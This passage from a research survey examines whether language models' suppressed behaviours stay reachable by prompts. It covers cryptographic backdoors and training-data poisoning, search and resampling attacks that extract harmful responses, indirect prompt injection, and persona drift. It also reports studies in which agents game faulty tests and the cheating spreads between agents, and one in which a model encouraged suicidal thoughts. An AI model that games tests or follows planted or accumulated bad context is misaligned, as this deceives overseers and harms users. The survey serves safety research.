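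They also prove that a guarantee for every transformer and every distribution requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. With the same vocabulary, there is a transformer for which at least 90% of the possible sets of 100 examples have a 38-token prompt that solves all the examples but at most a tenth of the whole distribution. The transformer associates each set with its own prompt, so the prompt only identifies which questions to answer correctly.

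Yu and colleagues summarize the two results as requiring more examples than prompt tokens, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors matter in practice. Although 100 examples outnumber 38 tokens, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, enough to encode the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions.

The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers all cases. A prompt such as "translate into French" may work on nearly every sentence even if someone tested it on only three. The condition also doesn't matter to someone who wants one particular output and can check whether the prompt produces it.

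### Triggers hidden by cryptography

If no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem, some cases of it are hard, but NP-completeness doesn't provide a way to generate them. Cryptography requires problems where nearly all randomly generated cases are hard and the person who generates a case also knows its solution.

The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for a typical input. Multiplying two primes is a standard candidate, because cryptographers believe that an ordinary computer cannot recover the primes from their product if they are large enough. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Even a proof that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm would not be enough, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in almost all others. A new algorithm could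 break a particular candidate.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such assumptions to prove that someone who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor in it. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. Anyone with the secret key can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

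The first guarantee covers a client who can only submit inputs and look at the results. This client cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen examples of triggers cannot create a new one without the key. The construction works for any model, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, they are enough to build backdoors that are undetectable in this setting.

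The second guarantee covers a client who also has the weights and the training data. For two simple types of network, no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. So no efficient search can find triggers more often in the backdoored networks than in the clean ones, because the difference in success rates would distinguish them. This guarantee requires more specific assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

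Both guarantees are about classifiers, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* describes later work that extends the second to a class of language models. That work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. These constructions are far from practical, and even the clean models must contain scrambled circuits. They aren't evidence that ordinary language models have hidden triggers. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient search can find every trigger in every possible model, even with full access to the weights.

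### Recognizing or reconstructing a trigger

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still recognize it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks a function with yes-or-no outputs and then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker changes the function so that its output differs on the trigger but stays the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and must tell which.

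The defender can learn from random examples what the function normally does, predict its output on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual output. Because the change affects so few inputs, the examples will probably not include any of them. This strategy is efficient whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. However, Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for general polynomial-size circuits. The positive result requires the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the change too easily.

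Whether a backdoor's trigger can be found also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned training data. The labels show which inputs should trigger the behavior, and the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

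Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labeled examples of triggers and doesn't address how to obtain them. For the 128-bit string, obtaining an example is the whole difficulty, because a single one would reveal the string, but someone who has none still has to search for it. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by keeping triggers rare.

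### Why search often succeeds

Most behaviors that developers want to suppress can be produced by many different prompts, not just by one random key, and a prompt that almost works often raises their probability. The search by Bhargava and colleagues, for instance, found short prompts for most of the likely tokens it targeted.

Wolf and colleagues point out that their proof constructs a prompt by a practical method, which they also used in their experiments. They draw text from a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. If the evidence doesn't vary too much, most long prompts from the true component work, so how long this search takes depends mainly on how closely the stand-in matches that component.

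Someone with access to the weights can get the kind of feedback that made the second bit string easy to find. A gradient shows how the score of a target output would change if the input vectors changed slightly. A text prompt can only switch from one token to another, so the gradient is an approximate guide, but it can be much better than guessing. It is of little use if the output doesn't change at all until the prompt is exactly right.

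In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how much gradients help in small transformers with one, two or four layers. They drew prompts from eight distributions, such as random sequences of Python tokens, and studied outputs that were the model's top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

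The two most accurate methods used importance sampling. They used gradients to favor prompts that produce the output, then corrected for this when counting successes. If the search made a prompt 10,000 times as likely as in the original distribution, each success with it counted as 1/10,000 of a success. Both methods did much better than plain sampling, which would almost never have produced the output within the budget.

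### Estimating a probability without finding a prompt

Estimating how rare an output is can be easier than finding a prompt for it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible. But the outputs look random, so a random input produces any given output with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

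They also tried two methods that estimate probabilities without finding successful prompts. Both fit a distribution to the model's internal vectors and extrapolate to rare cases. The better one was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. All their experiments concerned a single output token, while harmful behavior usually involves much longer outputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens in this setting, importance sampling often finds no successful prompt and returns an estimate of zero. The paper's alternative method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, a probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the token and generates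 similar ones.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method outperformed the best earlier method based on internal vectors in two of the three models and nearly tied with it in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A weakness of both methods is that the internal vectors they generate may not correspond to any actual prompt.

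*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of steps with whole responses and without access to the model's internals. It estimates, with as few as 200 evaluations, how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. It also tests the ten open-weight models for endless repetition. Length and repetition suit this method because they increase gradually. The method would fail on the 128-bit string because there are no intermediate steps between no insult and an insult.

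The probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues built from the token vectors of a separate language model. They describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

### Forecasts and repeated questions

A developer who has tested a model with 1,000 queries may want to know whether any of 100,000 future queries will produce a behavior that the test did not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the behavior and extrapolates from the highest values. The extrapolation assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

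Suppose the highest probability of a behavior is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, among 100 queries and e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, among 1,000. The negative logarithm has halved from 8 to 4, and the forecast assumes it will halve again with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore e⁻², or 0.14, for 10,000 queries and e⁻¹, or 0.37, for 100,000. A behavior that almost never appears in a small test could then be common for the worst query in a larger set.

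Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000. In the main test, the behavior was producing one specific harmful text per topic. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

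An attacker can sometimes get a harmful response by sampling the same prompt many times instead of searching for a better one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful response.

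| Model | With greedy decoding | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged whether the responses were harmful. With so many samples, wrongly flagging just one in 10,000 harmless responses would be enough to flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. The judge's error rate must have been lower than that for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, but the exact figures still depend on the judge.

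Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given request. They sampled from a version of the model that they had steered toward harmful responses, then corrected for the steering. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't meant as an attack, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the probability is low for others.

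## How far do these results bound what a deployed model will do?

How often a deployed model shows a behavior depends on the texts it receives and on how it responds to each one:

P(behavior) = Σ P(context) × P(behavior | context)

The sum covers every text that might come before the model's output. The theorems concern the last factor, the model's response to a given context. The other factor depends on the people and programs that use the model.

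Suppose one context in ten million leads to a certain behavior 90% of the time, and the rest never do. A test on 10,000 ordinary contexts has about a 0.1% chance of including one of those contexts. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce the behavior about nine times daily, and an attacker who knows one of those contexts would succeed in nine attempts out of ten.

### Three kinds of bound

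Only an exclusion theorem, which shows that a behavior is outside the reachable set, could support a promise that a model will never do something. An existence theorem shows that some prompt produces a behavior, and a sampling estimate shows how common a behavior is under a chosen distribution of prompts.

| Result | Kind of bound | Key assumption | Does a deployed system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
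| Suppressed behaviors (Wolf and colleagues) | Existence | The model contains a persistent ill-behaved component whose text keeps giving it away | Unknown |
| Jailbreaking (Su and colleagues) | Existence, for most models that training might produce | A new query can move the model's responses far enough toward harm | Plausible, but hard to measure |
| Controllability (Soatto and colleagues) | Existence | The model maps meanings one-to-one onto meanings | Unknown |
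| Surjectivity (Jiang and Haghtalab) | Existence | Someone can choose the input vectors freely | Not through a text interface |
| Universal approximation (Hsu and Lai) | Existence | One attention layer and a soft prompt | No |
| Turing completeness (Qiu and colleagues) | Existence | Specially designed weights and high precision | No |
| Universal computation with Gemini (Schuurmans and colleagues) | Existence | A loop outside the model and error-free responses | Only if someone builds the loop |
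| Self-attention control (Bhargava and colleagues) | Exclusion | One attention layer and an exact target vector | No |
| Limits of Bayesian prompting (Genewein and colleagues) | Exclusion | The model predicts like a mixture of its training tasks | At best approximately |
| Counting (Yu and colleagues) | Exclusion | The prompt is shorter than an arbitrary target string | Yes, if the limit covers the whole context |
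| Dilution (Yu and colleagues) | Exclusion | Bounded attention scores and a long enough text | Depends on the design, and the text may not fit in the context window |
| Tokens that never rank first (Demeter and colleagues) | Exclusion | The token's vector lies inside the convex hull | Rarely |
| Hardness of prompt search (Yu and colleagues) | Neither, since it concerns the cost of search | The transformer can be a worst case | No evidence that trained models are |
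| Sampled reachable sets (Cheng and colleagues) | Sampling | Prompts in use follow the test distribution | Only while use resembles the test |
| Forecasts of rare behavior (Jones and colleagues) | Sampling | Future queries follow the test distribution | Not if attackers adapt |

The broadest existence theorems, which cover every continuous or every computable function, assume weights or inputs that ordinary deployed systems don't have. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to ordinary text, but its main assumption is unverified. The counting argument is the most secure exclusion result, but it doesn't rule out any general kind of conduct, such as deception or rudeness.

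### Contexts with many authors

Most of these theorems treat the prompt as the work of one person with one aim. But in a deployed system, the operator writes standing instructions and the user writes requests. Agents also search the web, query databases, call other programs and keep information from one step to the next, as Nosrati and colleagues describe. Other agents may add messages. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger context windows and stored memory let text build up without any action by the user.

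Limiting the length of user messages therefore does not limit the length of the prompt. A user who may type only 200 words can still send an agent to a web page of 20,000 words. An attacker can also plant instructions on such a page for someone else's agent to read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

If a model is a mixture of components, evidence from different authors adds up. Suppose the log-odds of the ill-behaved component start at -20 and the operator's instructions lower them to -30. A retrieved forum thread then adds 15, notes saved from an earlier session add 10, and another agent's message adds 8. The log-odds are now 3, which gives the component a weight of 0.95. Any one of these three texts alone would have raised the log-odds to at most -15, and their authors may not have intended the combined effect.

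In a long task, the model may write most of the context itself. If the model is an ideal mixture and samples this text from its own distribution, the expected weight of each component stays the same. A component's weight can rise or fall in a particular run, but the chance that it ever climbs from w to one half is at most 2w. For an ill-behaved component that starts with a weight of two in a billion, that chance is at most four in a billion. If a model often drifted toward such a component without outside text, then either the component already had a substantial weight or the model would not be an ideal mixture.

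Models drift in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding that Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible cause: the system prompt loses influence as the rest of the text grows.

Such drift can also weaken unpleasant behavior. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models instructed to be sarcastic or cold moved back toward their default behavior over conversations of 100 turns. The sarcastic personas became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer. A prompt's effect on the first response is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the hundredth, whether the prompt is protective or harmful.

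### Shifts without an attacker

Geng and colleagues tested whether ordinary tasks change a model's positions. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety or politics, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The two models had initially disagreed on the safety questions, so these rates may not apply to less contested questions.

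In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, without a debate partner. Grok 4 then changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the web, the rates were between 1.7% and 10.8%. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

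Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool or action implied a position. After web research, GPT-5's choices shifted in 9.9% of cases, but its stated positions shifted in 1.7%. Asking a model for its views therefore may not reveal a change in what it does.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shifts inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the models' internal vectors over normal responses, and separately over responses in which the model played other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual helpful persona.

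They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The simulated users were not trying to break any safeguards.

The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position along this direction. If the position reflected evidence that builds up steadily over a conversation, as in the simplest mixture model, we would expect the latest message to matter less. But a model's position along this direction is not the same as the weight of a component in the mixture.

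In a separate test, Lu and colleagues assigned the models roles and then asked harmful questions. Distance from the usual persona correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. Some distant roles were harmless. For example, an angel is about as far from the usual persona as a demon but led to fewer harmful answers. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues designed such conversations to look for failures, so the results do not show how often real users would encounter these failures.

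### Examples that change unrelated answers

A few examples of bad advice can change a model's answers on other subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions on varied topics. They presented the same advice either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult.

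The share of misaligned responses stayed below 1% when the advice appeared in documents and was about 30 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier answers. The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. On these questions, 28.6% of responses were misaligned when the financial advice appeared as earlier answers, and 1.1% when it appeared in documents.

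The outcome depended mainly on whether the context invited the model to continue the behavior. In one test, telling the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the share of misaligned responses from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained sensible advice. In terms of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the evidence a sentence provides can depend heavily on the text around it, so a β measured in one format may not hold in another.

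The results also varied between models. Grok 4.1 often continued bad advice from its own earlier turns, but rarely did so when the advice came from a tool. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Even in Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as Gemini refused more often. The simplest mixture model predicts that the effect should strengthen as the context gets longer.

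An operator can sometimes prevent the shift. In four tests, an instruction to continue the bad advice led to misaligned responses 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message marked the advice as untrusted evidence, the model gave no misaligned responses out of 105 in each test. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks optimized to defeat this message, so these results are not evidence that no prompt can defeat it.

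### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share work can shift one another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent is one model session, and agents that worked for several rounds count once per round. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

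Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

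Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, in which code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The record gave agents both a working method and a sign that cheating was acceptable. Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time to separate the effects of the two. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record about an audit reversing the acceptance, so approval mattered. But many agents used the method even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them still cheated.

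Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When single agents read only a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbors at random after the first round, so the experiments that changed the record are stronger evidence of causation.

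On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheater does not always cause cheating to spread.

The effect depended on the text agents could see. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

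The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every cheating opportunity came from a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary projects.

### Does it matter that a behavior stays reachable?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens a behavior without removing it cannot make a model safe against adversarial prompts. In their discussion, they extend this to "any realistic alignment process" for models with fixed weights. Their theorem supports this only for models that contain a suitable ill-behaved component.

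A weaker version of this view is that such training gives no guarantee. This doesn't depend on the theorem, because a guarantee needs an exclusion result, and no exclusion result in the table covers conduct such as deception. The theorem would also imply that a guarantee is impossible for any model that meets its assumptions.

Researchers would need evidence of a persistent component to establish this stronger claim for a deployed model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides a hint of one. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, and the paper traces this to a few internal directions that exist before the fine-tuning. Adding these directions to the original model's computations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the directions are not components of the distribution over texts, and the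 experiment changed the model's computations directly rather than through a prompt.

A better test would select behaviors without knowing whether examples strengthen them, predict the prompt length each one needs, and then try prompts of that length. If a model kept returning to good behavior however long the bad text was, and a strong search found no exceptions, that would count against the claim. Liu and colleagues' negative results point in this direction, but they come from a small set of fixed formats, not a search.

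The opposing view is that reachability matters less if working prompts are hard to find, access to the model is limited, or the model lacks the capability the behavior requires. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory. But Theorem 1 gives a length that is sufficient to produce the behavior, and shorter prompts may also work, so a limit below that length does not guarantee safety.

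A limit on prompt length can guarantee that the ill-behaved component stays below a given weight only if there is also a maximum, B, on how much evidence any sentence can add to the log-odds. The component then needs at least about log(1/α)/B sentences to reach a weight of one half. With B = 5, a limit of ten sentences keeps the component below that weight only if α is less than about 2 × 10⁻²². B would also have to cover sentences chosen by an attacker, which may add far more evidence than typical ones, and the length limit would have to cover text from every author.

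Limiting access can reduce the number of attempts, which helps when each attempt has only a small chance of success. This protection fails if attackers can use many accounts, share prompts that work, or practice on a similar open model. If a model's weights are public, the developer can't limit attempts. The relevant evidence would be how often skilled attackers succeed with realistic time and access.

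Removing a capability works best against harms that require specialized knowledge. If the model doesn't have the knowledge, a short prompt can't bring it out, though an agent with web access may be able to look it up. Cheating on tests is harder to remove because it uses the same programming skills as honest work. To show that a capability is gone and not just hidden, researchers would have to show that strong prompts and brief fine-tuning don't recover it.

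Developers can also change the model's computations while it runs. Lu and colleagues kept internal vectors from moving too far from the model's usual persona, which cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests. The modified model still defines a probability distribution over texts, so Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to it if that distribution meets the theorem's assumptions.

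Restricting what the surrounding system can do sets a firmer limit. An agent with no means of making payments can't make one, whatever its prompt contains. Liu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the tools they need. This limit doesn't depend on a theory of the model, but it covers only actions that the operator can block without making the system useless.

The difficulty of finding a prompt does not prevent behavior that ordinary contexts bring out. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated after reading a teammate's work, without anyone searching for a prompt to make them do so. To show that reachability matters little, researchers would therefore have to test models on long, realistic tasks with text from many authors, as well as against attackers.
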